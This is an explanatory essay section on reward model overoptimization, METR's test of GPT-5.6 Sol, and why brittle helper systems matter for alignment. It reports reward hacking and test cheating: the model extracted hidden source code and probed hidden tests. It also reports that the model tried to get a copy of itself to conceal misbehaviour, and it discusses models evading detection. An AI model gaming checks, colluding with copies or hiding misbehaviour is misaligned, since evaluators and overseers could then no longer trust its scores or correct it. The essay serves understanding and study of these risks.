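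### When a learner finds the errors of its scorer

Some failures that involve no outside attacker have causes beyond chance or changed conditions. They can arise when developers train a language model by trial and error, which requires a score for each answer. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers ask them to compare some pairs and use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

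The reward model can be accurate but brittle, like any other predictor. Suppose it gives answers the correct score, from 1 to 9, except that one answer in 1,000 is gibberish that it scores 10. If the language model produces one answer per question, users see gibberish 0.1% of the time. If the developer generates 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, users see gibberish 63% of the time. The reward model is just as accurate in both cases, but choosing the highest score favours answers that it overrates.

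Training has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. It can also lead to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is always better. The language model then learns to write ever longer answers, beyond the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments.

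To measure the effect, the researchers needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human judgments would have been too expensive. They used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and used the large one to check whether the answers were really improving.

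At first they were. Then quality peaked and fell, even as the small reward models' scores continued to rise. When Gao and colleagues picked the best of $n$ answers, true quality followed the formula

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

$R$ is the improvement in quality over the original model, and $d$ measures how far the chosen answers differ from that model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly errors reduce it as $d$ grows. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, choosing the best of ten answers improves quality by 0.83, and choosing the best of 148 improves it by 1.00, the maximum. Choosing the best of 60,000 improves it by only 0.66, which is less than choosing the best of ten.

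Gao and colleagues found this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above, followed a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall. Reward models were harder to exploit when they were larger or trained on more data. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

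The large reward model stands in for human judges, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what judges choose and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurred when language models were trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, which used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the rise and fall as an established pattern, both with and without a reward model.

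### A test score that depends on how one counts cheating

A model can also exploit a scorer's errors in a test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

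| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Cheating was one difficulty, and another was that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

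The example differs from reward-model training because the model was taking a test, not learning from its score, and the weaknesses were in the testing software, not in a learned predictor. But in both cases, flaws in the scorer meant that high scores were no longer reliable evidence of good work.

These cases resemble security failures because training, or the model's own problem-solving, leads to the inputs that a scorer gets wrong, however rare they are in ordinary use. But they also resemble accidents because no outsider wants the system to fail. A developer can't solve the problem by blocking outsiders, because the search for high scores is part of how the system learns or works. Training also doesn't require any intent to deceive, since even a simple procedure that favours high scores will favour overrated answers.

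### Why this could matter for alignment

The 2018 tutorial by Mądry and Kolter named alignment as a third reason to care about brittleness, alongside security and safety. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains the connection in detail. Many plans for making advanced AI behave as people intend rely on helper systems, such as a reward model that scores the main system or a tool that inspects it for hidden problems. If the helpers are brittle and the main system learns to exploit them, the plans can fail even without an outside attacker, a threat the essay calls "internal, not external". Disconnecting the main system from the internet would not remove this threat, because the helpers still have to interact with it.

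The risk depends on how developers use the helper. The essay rates it as high when the main system trains on a helper's scores, because the system can then raise its score by exploiting the helper's errors. It rates the risk as low to medium when the main system imitates human examples, although imitation also tends to limit the system to about human ability. A tool that only checks the finished system gets the same rating. But if developers adjust the training each time a system fails the check, they may eventually produce one that passes but still has the underlying fault.

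The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they will do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These subjective estimates rely partly on the attacks that defeated the Go program KataGo, which may be a poor guide to more general systems.

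Critics can object that a reward model doesn't have to be right about every possible answer, only about the answers the language model currently gives. If people keep judging new answers, they will notice the overrated ones, and developers can retrain the reward model. Brittleness would then mainly increase the amount of human feedback needed. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning partly supports this. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, improves the final quality by

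$$\beta d\log k.$$

Each further gain takes more work, however, since going from ten rounds to 100 helps only as much as going from one to ten. The method also fails if people share the reward model's mistake. In an earlier experiment that both Gao and colleagues and the FAR.AI essay cite, a simulated robot hand fooled the human judges because it had learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

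Another objection is that better models may solve the problem. The experiments by Gao and colleagues also offer some support for this. Larger reward models were more robust, and a larger language model exploited a given reward model no more than a smaller one did. But they compared only two sizes of language model, both far weaker than current ones. Robustness also has to improve fast enough to keep up with the systems that optimise against it.

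The strongest reason to doubt that the problem is catastrophic is that the known failures are mostly harmless and easy to see. Overlong answers waste people's time, and language model companies have good commercial reasons to fix them. Cheating on a test can matter more, because people use the results to decide how dangerous a model is. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had provided.

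METR found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. But OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had only become better at avoiding detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether the model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.
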